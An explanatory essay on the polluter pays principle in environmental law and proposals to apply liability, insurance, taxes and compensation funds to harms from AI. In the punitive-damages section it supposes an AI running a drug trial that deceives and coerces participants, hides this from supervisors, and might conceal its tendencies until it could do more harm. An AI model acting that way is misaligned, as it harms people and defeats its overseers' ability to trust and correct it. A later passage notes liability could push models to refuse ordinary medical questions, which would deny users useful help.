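# The polluter pays principle applied to harms from AI

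## The polluter pays principle in environmental law since 1972

The polluter pays principle is the rule that polluters should pay to prevent pollution and, in broader versions, for the damage it does. Governments first agreed on it internationally in 1972, through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies. It has since become part of treaties, European Union law and much national legislation. The United States never codified the principle, but its Superfund law of 1980 is one of the harshest applications of it. In the 2020s lawyers and economists began to propose the same tools (liability, compulsory insurance, compensation funds and taxes) for harm from AI. Few of them use the phrase "polluter pays", and most speak instead of externalities, the idea behind the economic case for the principle.

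### Externalities and the price of harm

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who carry it out or their customers. For example, a factory might emit 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant a year, each doing $20 of damage to people downwind. The damage comes to $20,000 a year, and the factory bears none of it. A filter costing $12 a tonne would catch 600 of those tonnes, and the other 400 would need a better filter at $30 a tonne. If the owner doesn't have to pay for the damage, he has no financial reason to buy either filter.

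Now the government charges $20 for every tonne emitted. The first filter costs $7,200 and saves $12,000 in tax, so the owner buys it. The second would cost $12,000 and save only $8,000, so the owner pays the $8,000 tax instead. Economists regard this as the right outcome, since spending $30 per tonne to avert $20 of harm leaves society poorer. The charge is a Pigouvian tax, named after the British economist Arthur Pigou, which is a tax on a harmful activity set equal to the external harm done by one more unit of it. It internalizes the external cost, meaning that the party causing the cost has to pay it and so takes it into account when making decisions. The $8,000 goes to the treasury, so the neighbours, who still breathe the remaining 400 tonnes, receive nothing unless the government passes the money on.

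### From paying for prevention to paying for damage

The 1972 principle was narrower than a Pigouvian tax. Under the OECD's *Guiding Principles Concerning the International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972), the polluter pays for the measures that public authorities decide on to keep the environment "in an acceptable state". If the authorities order the $12 filter, the factory pays $7,200 for it and owes nothing for the remaining $8,000 of damage. New environmental rules were arriving quickly, and governments worried that a country that paid for its own factories' filters would give those factories an advantage over foreign competitors. The principle was therefore mainly a rule against subsidies. The OECD's *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002) pointed out that it did not even imply that the polluter had to pay anything to anyone.

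Later texts widened the principle. The OECD's *Recommendation concerning the Application of the Polluter-Pays Principle to Accidental Pollution* (1989) extended it to accidents at hazardous installations, so an operator could owe the cost of cleaning up and rehabilitating the polluted environment, but not compensation for victims' economic losses. In Principle 16 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments undertook to promote the internalization of environmental costs, on the approach that the polluter should "in principle, bear the cost of pollution". Qualifications such as "should endeavour" and "due regard to the public interest" leave governments much room to avoid this commitment, but it covers the cost of pollution itself, whereas the 1972 principle covered the cost of measures against pollution.

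European law turned the principle into enforceable duties. The European treaties have included it since 1987. Article 191(2) of the consolidated text (European Union, 2012) bases environmental policy on the rule "that the polluter should pay", but does not define the polluter or the payment. *Directive 2004/35/CE of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2004), usually called the Environmental Liability Directive, supplied some of the detail. Under Article 3, businesses in a list of riskier occupations are liable for environmental damage regardless of fault. Other businesses are liable only for damage to protected species and habitats, and only if they were at fault or negligent. A liable operator must restore what it damaged and also make up for the loss in the years before recovery, for instance by improving another site.

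Under the definition in the European Commission's *Fitness Check of the Polluter Pays Principle (PPP)* (2026), the polluter should pay to prevent, control and remedy pollution, and also for what it costs society in health, lost ecosystem services and economic harm. Across 76 pieces of legislation, the Commission found the principle relatively well applied to prevention and control, which were the costs it covered in 1972, but found no sector in which polluters fully cover the damage they do. Environmental taxes in the EU raised €341 billion in 2023, much less than even partial estimates of that damage.

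### Five instruments

Governments apply the principle mainly through taxes, two kinds of liability, funds and insurance. These differ most in what someone has to find out before anyone pays.

Under negligence, a party is liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. If a court considers the $12 filter reasonable, an owner who left it out must pay for the damage, but an owner who fitted it owes nothing for the remaining 400 tonnes. Under strict liability, a party is liable for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, so the owner who fitted the filter also pays the neighbours their $8,000. Both rules lead the owner to buy the filter, but only strict liability makes the owner consider the remaining harm when deciding how much to produce or whether to run the plant.

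Strict liability spares the claimant from having to prove negligence, which can be impossible. In the early 1980s, Denmark and the Netherlands set up public funds to clean seriously contaminated land, then tried to recover the money from the companies responsible. According to the European Commission, they largely failed because they could not prove that the companies had been negligent many years earlier. European countries gradually moved to strict liability for such sites.

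| Instrument | What one must know about cause | What one must know about amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pigouvian tax | That the activity does harm in general, and how much of it each taxpayer carries on | The harm done by one more unit |
| Negligence | That this defendant's lack of care caused this claimant's harm | The claimant's loss, and what reasonable care would have involved |
| Strict liability | That this defendant's activity caused this claimant's harm | The claimant's loss |
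| Levy-financed fund | That the harm is of a kind the levied industry produces | The likely total of claims, to set the levy |
| Compulsory insurance | Whatever the liability rule behind it demands | The likely number and size of claims, to set the premium |

Attribution, which means showing whose conduct caused a given harm and how much of it, is therefore a much heavier burden for liability than for taxes and funds. Courts can reduce that burden. In litigation over an Italian refinery company, the EU's Court of Justice allowed member states to presume that an operator caused contamination when its plant is near the site and uses the substances found there. The operator then has to rebut the presumption.

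Insurance ensures that money is available when an operator has a duty to pay but, unlike the other measures, does not create that duty. *A Practical Guidance on Financial Provision for Environmental Liabilities*, published by IMPEL, a European network of environmental regulators, addresses cases where an operator is insolvent or dissolved and the public would otherwise have to pay. In 1989 the OECD accepted that pooling accident risks through insurance or a common fund is consistent with the polluter pays principle, because operators still pay through premiums or contributions.

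### Superfund

The fullest test of these tools is the US Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, known as Superfund. Congress passed it after the scandal at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that developers had built around an old chemical dump. Responsibility for pollution was especially hard to attribute because many firms had sent waste to the same sites over decades, often lawfully, and by 1980 some had lost their records and others no longer existed.

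Congress made liability for the clean-up strict and retroactive, so polluters are liable even if they took care and the dumping was legal at the time. The European Commission lists four liable groups: current owners and operators of a site, those who owned or operated it when the dumping happened, those who arranged for the disposal, and transporters who chose the site. Courts also read the law as imposing joint and several liability, under which the government can make any one responsible party pay the whole loss, and that party must then recover shares from the others. If ten firms used a dump and seven have since dissolved, the government can make the remaining three pay for all ten without working out which firm sent which waste. The three must then settle how to divide the cost. Where no solvent polluter remained, the money came from a trust fund, which Congress financed mainly through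 taxes on crude oil and chemicals.

Superfund clean-ups have been slow, but their results are respectable. By the mid-2020s the Environmental Protection Agency had placed about 1,800 sites on its priority list and removed roughly a quarter of them. The agency usually estimates that responsible parties carry out or pay for around 70% of clean-ups. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (2011), by Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti, compared births close to sites with births slightly further away, before and after clean-up, and found that clean-up cut congenital anomalies by 20 to 25%. An earlier paper by Greenstone and Justin Gallagher, *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?* (2008), compared neighbourhoods around sites that made the first priority list with those around sites that narrowly missed it. House prices barely differed, although the average clean-up cost about $43 million.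 The two findings can both be right, because buyers may not notice a health benefit that shows up only in birth records.

In *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992), Jan Paul Acton and Lloyd Dixon of the RAND Corporation found that 88% of what insurers spent on Superfund claims went on transaction costs, mostly legal ones, compared with 21% for very large industrial firms. Much of the insurers' spending went on disputes with their own customers over whether old policies covered a liability that Congress had created after the insurers wrote them. Those costs resulted more from the law's retroactivity than from joint and several liability, so a similar law that applied only to future conduct would avoid much of them.

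The tax was politically vulnerable. It lapsed at the end of 1995 and Congress did not reinstate it until 2021 and 2022, so for a quarter of a century general taxpayers increasingly paid to clean up the sites that nobody else would.

The international regime for oil spills from tankers has worked more smoothly, partly because there are few tankers and spilled oil is hard to hide. It began with conventions dating from 1969 and 1971, which governments rewrote in 1992. The shipowner is strictly liable up to a cap that rises with the size of the ship, and owners of all but the smaller tankers must carry insurance. Above the cap, a fund pays for further damage, up to a combined limit of somewhat under $300 million per incident. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea finance the fund. A fisherman whose nets are oiled has to prove the loss and its link to the spill,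 but does not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

### What the principle leaves undecided

None of the founding texts settles who the polluter is. A 1975 Council recommendation, quoted by the European Commission, included anyone who "creates conditions leading to" environmental damage. Where pollution involves a chain of firms, the recommendation suggested charging at the point where there are fewest firms and control is easiest. The polluter in this sense is whoever is convenient to charge. OECD officials described it in 1992 as "simply the first to pay", free to pursue whoever was really at fault. The Court of Justice has required a closer connection to the pollution. In a case about a marine oil spill, it held that the oil's seller and the ship's charterer could have to pay for the clean-up, but only if they had contributed to the risk of the spill.

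Neither approach works for diffuse harm, which is spread over so many people, or comes from so many sources, that no single claim can cover it. Nitrates and pesticides from farming are the main reason European groundwater fails its chemical standards, and authorities struggle to recover the cost because no single farm caused the pollution.

Whether the principle covers lawful pollution is equally unsettled. On the strict reading, as the OECD explained in 2002, a factory that meets its standards owes no tax or compensation for its remaining emissions. Campaigners read the principle more broadly. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of green groups, says in *How to apply the polluter pays principle to the PFAS pollution crisis* (2025) that it has grown to cover damage from pollution below legal limits. But Elliott and Esty write in *Environmental Law for the 21st Century* (2023)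 that it is "exceedingly difficult" to win compensation in court for a harm that continues with a regulator's approval.

The largest dispute of this kind is now before the US Supreme Court. Boulder County in Colorado is among the local governments suing fossil fuel companies for climate damage, and the companies reply that the federal Clean Air Act and the Constitution bar the claims. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Camacho & Glicksman on The Polluter-Pays Principle and its Enemies*, 2026), Alejandro Camacho and Robert Glicksman argue that the Act expressly preserves state remedies. Some states have passed laws instead of relying on lawsuits, as Vermont did with its Climate Superfund Act.

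Critics also suspect that paying buys permission to pollute. The OECD denied this, saying that the polluter must limit the pollution and bear the cost of doing so. But a pure Pigouvian tax does let the factory emit its last 400 tonnes for $8,000, and Elliott and Esty object to that. They argue that charging for a harm is not an adequate remedy where it is reasonably possible to stop it, and that pricing should come second to technical controls. Their evidence is the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Elliott helped to write. The Act exposed polluters to multi-billion-dollar costs and reduced the number of spills by 60%, but it did not prevent the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the largest spill in American history. Bartl and Leone (2025), in *Polluters Pay and the Double Disembedding*, go further. In their account, the principle once had a curative purpose, to compensate people harmed by pollution.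 It lost that purpose as economists came to accept that a gain large enough to compensate the victims in theory need not actually be paid to them. They call what remains "a very cheap license to deplete".

### Coase's objection

Ronald Coase attacked the premise that one side causes the harm in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that harm is reciprocal, since the smoke hurts the neighbours only because they live there, and stopping it hurts the factory. The sensible aim is therefore to avoid the larger harm at the lower cost. Suppose the neighbours could shut out the smoke themselves for $5 a tonne. A $20 tax would still lead the factory to fit a $12 filter, wasting $7. Coase also argued that if the two sides can bargain cheaply, the law need not decide who is to blame. If the filter were the only remedy, neighbours with a right to clean air would insist on it, and neighbours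 without that right would offer the factory between $12 and $20 a tonne to install it. The factory would fit the filter in both cases, and only who pays would change. The OECD has conceded that a payment from victim to polluter can sometimes be the most efficient solution.

In practice the bargain seldom happens, as Coase recognized. Ten thousand people who each lose $2 will not organize to negotiate, and each would rather let the others pay. Paying factories to stop polluting also makes polluting factories more profitable to own, so over time more of them appear. Many people also reject the symmetry. Elliott and Esty, for example, hold that the right to go on harming others is no more tradable than the right to break into someone's home.

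Part of the objection still holds. It gives a reason to charge whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, which is usually, though not always, the polluter. OECD officials reached nearly the same test. According to the European Commission, they chose to charge the operator of a plant because the operator is usually in the best position to prevent pollution and limit its consequences cost-effectively. When the operator clearly could not have prevented the accident, the authorities could charge someone else.

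## The case for liability and compulsory insurance, 2022 to 2025

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has made one of the fullest arguments for applying the economics of pollution to AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) pointed out that the developers of a powerful AI system do not bear the risk that, for example, terrorists use it to build a bioweapon. That risk is an externality, and Weil would make developers bear it through tort law, which lets people sue over injuries other than broken contracts. Weil thinks a tax works better for carbon dioxide, because every tonne does similar damage and nobody can trace a flood to one tonne, whereas the victims of an AI system can more often identify it. A McGill University thesis is unusual in invoking the polluter pays principle by name as a basis for dividing liability for AI harm.

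### The risk that remains after reasonable care

Suppose a developer runs all the customary safety tests before releasing a model, and a criminal then bypasses its safeguards and uses it for a massive internet scam. Weil argued in *Your AI Breaks It?* that under negligence law the developer would probably owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Courts look for an established precaution that the developer skipped and that would have prevented the harm. They rarely ask whether the activity itself was worth the risk. If an SUV driver runs someone over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether they needed such a large car.

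The developer is then like the factory owner who fitted the $12 filter and owed nothing for the remaining 400 tonnes. Weil thinks the gap matters more for AI because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe, so a developer can follow best practice and still leave a great deal of risk. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the scam whatever tests it had run, so it would have a reason to delay a release or invent safeguards that no court would yet require.

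American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the training and release of advanced AI the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models strictly liable for catastrophes.

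### Harm too large to pay for

Strict liability cannot take more from a company than the company has. Suppose a release carries a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. A developer worth $50 billion could lose at most $50 billion, so it expects to pay 0.2% of that, or $100 million. It would turn down a $500 million safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $2 billion of expected harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is most extreme for human extinction, after which nobody could sue. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

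Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, from near misses, which are smaller harms that could easily have been much worse. Courts would award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it cannot recruit enough people honestly, it deceives and coerces participants into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then causes 100 participants $100,000 of harm each. A system that waited longer might have concealed its tendencies until it could do far more damage. If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it divides the expected harm of $2 billion among the 100 injured participants. Each receives $20 million in punitive damages plus $100,000 in compensation.

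In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system. In the drug trial it is $2 billion.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, here $100,000.
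- CT is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct, here $10 million.
- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, which measures how far precautions against the injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

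Each participant suffered a hundredth of the harm, and the injuries are alike, so EP/EA is 1 and S is $20 million. The elasticities matter when a system fails in several ways. If the system had also made billing errors, with an elasticity of 0.2 against an average of 0.5, overcharged patients would receive 40% of the amount based on their losses alone. Without that adjustment, a developer could reduce what it owes by suppressing visible but minor failures while leaving the dangerous ones in place.

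The example works only if the near miss was certain to happen. If the trial instead had a one in ten chance of going wrong in this way, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $200 million, which is again far too little. The award would have to be $20 billion. The formula produces that figure if CT is the harm expected in advance, which is now $1 million, but Weil suggests measuring CT by the harm the system actually did, which gives an award of $2 billion.

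Rarer near misses therefore require larger awards, and at some point the award is more than the company can pay. Weil accepts this limit. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are ten, they can cover only ten times that loss. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan, Weil said that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. With ten near misses, punitive damages could then cover a $100 billion disaster, a tenth of the one in the example. If developers expect no near misses, the prospect of punitive damages will not influence them. Weil sees no strong reason to think near misses will be rare, but a scheme aimed at the worst cases needs more assurance that they will not be.

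It may also be impossible to estimate N. Weil suggests that testers list the routes by which a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate whether the system could take each one and how likely it would be to do so. Adding up the expected harms gives a minimum for N. Weil responds to the objection that such numbers are guesswork by arguing that any safety policy rests on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury has seen how the system failed, whereas a regulator writing rules in advance has not. This is only partly convincing, because a cheap safety test may be worth requiring whether the risk is 0.2% or 0.02%, but the punitive damages would be ten times higher in the first case.

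American law is a further obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would exclude most developers that followed normal practice. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil says there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened, and expects legislation to be a more likely route than the courts. A statute could drop the malice requirement but not the constitutional limits on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the ratio in the drug trial is 200 to 1.

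### Could negligence do the same work?

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) proposed using tort law to fill the gap until governments regulate AI, and to supplement regulation afterwards. They pointed out that lawsuits can take years or even decades, that the parties usually settle before a court can set a precedent, and that regulation can require precautions against harms that exceed everything a company owns. Weil replied that regulators understand the technology less well than developers do, so they can enforce established practices but cannot easily make companies look for better ones. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since Weil also wants legislation and accepts some direct regulation, such as requirements for security against hackers working for foreign states.

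In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan gives a more fundamental defence of negligence, arguing that Weil describes it too narrowly. Releasing a product can itself be negligent, on this view, if the remaining risk is unreasonable. Pennsylvania's highest court said the same in 2014 about drugs too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

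Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability charges a developer for all the harm its model does, although many of the benefits go to people who never pay the developer. Suppose users ask a model what dose of a common medicine is safe. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it may train the model to refuse the question, and everyone else loses useful advice. Weil would reward such benefits with subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer would still save money by making the model refuse. This is a good argument against strict liability for everyday advice, but it has less force against strict liability for bioweapons, where society usually wants the model to refuse.

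The two also disagree about what happens when a company cannot pay. In one of Ramakrishnan's illustrations, a developer has assets of $5 billion and its model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three safety regimes:

| Safety regime | Cost of the regime | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
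| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic regime, because it can never lose more than its $5 billion. Under negligence, the developer adopts the advanced regime if the court regards it as reasonable care, because that regime then costs $50 million in all, which is less than $60 million. But if the court requires the comprehensive regime, the developer stays with the basic one and risks bankruptcy. Negligence therefore helps only when the required care costs less than the company stands to lose without it. Ramakrishnan accepts that the threat of insolvency weakens negligence too.

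Ramakrishnan would extend negligence so that developers owe a duty of care against some economic and emotional injuries that the law now mostly doesn't cover, such as a customer's losses when an AI sales agent defrauds them. Also, if a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the jury could infer negligence from the behaviour alone. The victim would not have to find an expert willing to testify against the developer. These changes would bring negligence close to strict liability for the most flagrant failures. The sharpest remaining disagreement would be over people who misuse a model that works as intended.

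Other scholars resist a single strict rule. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls across-the-board strict liability for AI a "siren song". In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the kind of harm and how AI is used.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposes that private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees certify developers who volunteer, and that certified developers gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Ball grants in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that advocates of liability "have a point". But the proposal would leave victims of misuse without a claim against the certified developer, and it would give the developer little reason to do more than the certifier requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues had already warned that conditional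 protection of this kind could freeze safety practices at an early stage.

In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote a newspaper article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". By 2026 Ramakrishnan had become more pessimistic about liability in general and was arguing that governments urgently need to regulate because dangerous capabilities are emerging. Under any liability rule, a company that tests its model for dangers may be producing evidence for people who later sue it. This could discourage the research everyone else relies on to understand the risks.

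### Tracing an injury to a company

All these rules require the victim to show who caused the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Even when the model is known, one company may have trained it, another adapted it and a third sold it to the user. Weil told Filan that the victim might be able to sue all three, under strict liability for any step that was abnormally dangerous and under negligence for the rest. In states with joint and several liability, the victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them, as the government can under Superfund.

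Coase's test of who can avoid the harm most cheaply settles some of these cases. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model and carelessly adapts it to diagnose rare diseases. The university should pay for a wrong diagnosis because it could have prevented the error more easily than the original developer. If a model will give anyone instructions for a cyberattack, the developer is usually better placed to prevent this than the company that resells access. The test does not help when nobody knows which model the attacker used.

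Courts have dealt with missing evidence of this kind before. Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy developed cancer decades later and could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let them claim damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. The legal scholar Anat Lior has suggested such market-share liability as a possible answer for AI. If three developers held 50%, 30% and 20% of the relevant market, a victim who lost $1 million would collect $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000 from them. But DES was the same drug whoever made it, whereas AI models differ greatly in their safeguards. A careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with the same market share, which removes much of the incentive that liability should provide.

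Under negligence, a victim who has identified the developer must still connect the injury to the developer's mistake. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the victim must show that the test would have revealed the problem. Weil regards this as another reason for strict liability, since nobody can trace that connection through the inner workings of a model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement. In 1998, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

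Neither rule works well for models that anyone can download. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of its use, but it has no such records once people run copies themselves. Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to release models in the riskier way, especially under strict liability, where choosing the safer way doesn't help the developer in court. Weil concedes that tort law can't address some harms. Nobody could sue over election interference, or over an open release that helped competitors catch up and so pushed another company into releasing a dangerous system too early.

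### Insurance, caps and shared losses

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the amount of cover. The developer could deploy the model only if it could afford a policy or raise enough capital from investors to insure itself. It would therefore face a cost before anything went wrong. Insurers would also judge the risk more cautiously than developers, which matters because the developers who most underestimate the danger may otherwise be the most eager to release their models.

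The potential losses are too large for insurers to cover. If the $50 billion developer bought a $10 billion policy, $60 billion would be available after a catastrophe, and the expected payment would rise only from $100 million to $120 million. A policy for the full $1 trillion would cost at least $2 billion, which is the right price, but no insurer could honour it. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers may be poor at supervising their customers and may be unable to price such unprecedented risks.

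The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires plant operators to carry insurance and caps their liability, so the public bears any loss above the cap. Weil objects that this approach makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but no one can yet write rules that would make highly capable AI safe, so Weil wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the cap. A $100 billion cap would hardly change the incentives of a company worth $50 billion, while a $5 billion cap would remove most of them.

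The government could also act as insurer of last resort, as Cristian Trout proposed for AI in 2024. It would charge each developer a compulsory fee based on the risk, which Trout would set by surveying experts. A $2 billion fee would make the developer in the example pay the full expected cost in advance, even though the developer could never pay for the catastrophe itself. Such a fee is close to a tax on risky models. It also requires someone to estimate N before the system has failed, without the evidence that a near miss would give a jury.

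Rival developers could instead bear the uninsured loss. The nuclear scheme partly works this way, since every reactor operator must contribute up to a fixed amount after a large accident. If five AI developers worth $50 billion each guaranteed one another's liabilities, victims could claim up to $250 billion, and the group would expect to pay $500 million of the $2 billion. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil similarly notes that joint liability raises the largest harm companies can pay for by less than a factor of ten. Sharing liability would give each developer a reason to watch the others. But careful companies would also pay for careless ones' mistakes, which is hard to justify unless they can inspect their rivals' work and have some power to stop it.

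## Compensation funds and taxes for widespread AI harms, 2024 to mid-2026

Some harms from AI could be expensive in total even if no single victim has a lawsuit worth bringing. For example, if AI makes cyberattacks more common, a state might spend millions repairing its computer systems without learning which attacks involved AI. In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) proposed that states recover such costs from AI developers and from large companies that adopt AI too hastily, using Vermont's Climate Superfund Act as a model. According to Georgetown Law's *The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes*, states that pass climate superfund laws are turning to the polluter pays principle, with the federal Superfund law of 1980 as their template.

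### Vermont's climate bill

The Act applies to fossil fuel companies responsible for more than 1 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions. It counts emissions from 1995 to 2024, according to VermontBiz's *Judge hears arguments in first court challenge to climate superfund law* (2026). Each company owes a share of the state's climate costs in proportion to its emissions, even if it broke no law. A company that produced 1% of the emissions would owe $20 million if climate change cost Vermont $2 billion. The state does not have to show which company's oil caused the floods of July 2023.

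The charge is for past emissions, so it cannot reduce them. Frazier wanted AI companies to expect a charge before they caused harm, so that a developer might hold back a model likely to help hackers.

The US Chamber of Commerce and the federal government have each sued to block Vermont's climate superfund law. Vermont replied that it was raising money and protecting its residents, not regulating emissions, according to WTOP's *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026). A federal judge heard both cases in March 2026 but had not ruled by the start of September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*.

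By then New York's version, which would have charged fossil fuel companies $75 billion over 25 years, had lost in court. On 31 August, a federal judge held that the Clean Air Act and the federal government's authority over foreign affairs override it (Jones, *Climate Superfund Ruling Tests State Laws*, 2026). A second judge agreed on 23 September and permanently barred the state from enforcing the law (Jones, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*, 2026). Neither ruling binds the Vermont court, but both states must follow an earlier appeals court decision against New York City's climate lawsuit, so Vermont's prospects look poor.

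Frazier had hoped that other states could learn from Vermont how to write an AI law that would survive a challenge. So far, though, the courts have mostly ruled on whether states may charge for emissions at all. Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026) notes that the first judge did not rule on the remaining constitutional objections. An AI superfund would not conflict with the Clean Air Act, though Congress could pass an AI law that preempted it. The foreign affairs ruling is a more immediate problem, because it would bar New York from billing foreign oil producers, and a state that billed a Chinese AI developer could face the same objection.

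### Dividing the cost of cyberattacks

Frazier thinks it may be easier than it looks to divide the bill, because a handful of companies dominate the market for advanced models. Suppose a state spends $100 million recovering from cyberattacks and decides that AI is responsible for 30% of the cost. It then bills three developers for $30 million. It could divide the sum by market share, or by how much of the misuse investigators trace to each developer's models:

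| Developer | Market share | Bill by market share | Share of traced misuse | Bill by traced misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $15 million | 10% | $3 million |
| B | 30% | $9 million | 20% | $6 million |
| C | 20% | $6 million | 70% | $21 million |

Developer A pays five times as much if charged by market share instead of traced misuse. Developer C, which has the weakest safeguards, pays three and a half times as much if charged by traced misuse instead of market share. Investigators would trace only some attacks, so tracing is less fair than it looks. Misuse would be easiest to trace when a model's developer keeps good records and reports what it finds, so developers could be penalized for being transparent. Misuse of models that people download and run themselves would often go untraced.

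The bills depend more on the 30% share attributed to AI than on the choice of method. If the true share is 10%, all six bills fall by two thirds, and developer C owes $7 million under the traced-misuse method instead of $21 million. At 60%, it owes $42 million. To estimate the true share, the state would have to know how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. Criminals broke into computers long before they had language models, and an attacker who used one to write some code might have managed without it. Frazier calls it "a big assumption" that anyone could trace a meaningful fraction of attacks to advances in AI. Vermont has a similar problem estimating how much of its flood damage is due to climate change, but it can use physical models of the atmosphere, and no comparable model exists for crime.

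### Funds for people who cannot sue

Frazier's scheme would repay the state, but a fund can also pay injured people directly. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) proposed one modelled on the schemes that repay customers when a bank fails. They were concerned with unforeseeable harms, because courts usually limit liability to foreseeable ones. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of every wolf photo. If a system hurt someone by failing in such an unexpected way, the victim might lose in court, but the fund would still pay. It would also cover cases too complex or expensive to litigate.

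They would make negligence harder to prove as well. Under a well-known American test, the Hand formula, a company is negligent if the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L) exceeds the burden of preventing it (B). Erdélyi and Erdélyi would add the social value of AI innovation (U) to the burden, so that a company is negligent only if

P × L > B + U

Under the original test, a developer that skips a $1 million precaution is negligent if the precaution would have prevented $1.5 million of expected harm. If the court sets U at $600,000, the developer is not negligent, and the fund might have to pay for harm that the developer could have prevented at a reasonable cost. It therefore matters who finances the fund.

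Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, considered a broader scheme for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) examined a no-fault fund that would publish a list of harms and the compensation for each. Claimants would have to show only that the harm happened and was on the list. Haykel's main precedent is the US vaccine injury programme, which has paid over $4 billion since the 1980s.

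A European fund could cover the systems that the EU's AI Act classes as "high-risk" and subjects to extra safety duties, such as AI that serves as a safety component in a product. Providers of those systems would pay into the fund, and anyone injured by the systems could claim without proving a defect. The fund could keep claims simple by leaving property damage and financial loss to the courts, but it would then not compensate most victims of scams and cyberattacks.

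| Design | Who pays in | Who can claim | What happens to lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi's guarantee schemes | The AI industry, at least in part, and preferably by compulsion | People whose lawsuits would fail or cost too much | They continue alongside the fund |
| A European fund tied to the AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, or distributors when the provider is outside the EU | People with physical or psychological injuries, and some relatives of those who die | They continue for other losses, and the fund could sue those responsible |
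| Haykel's no-fault scheme | The AI industry | Victims of listed harms from AI agents | They could continue for severe harms, or the fund could sue to recover its payments |

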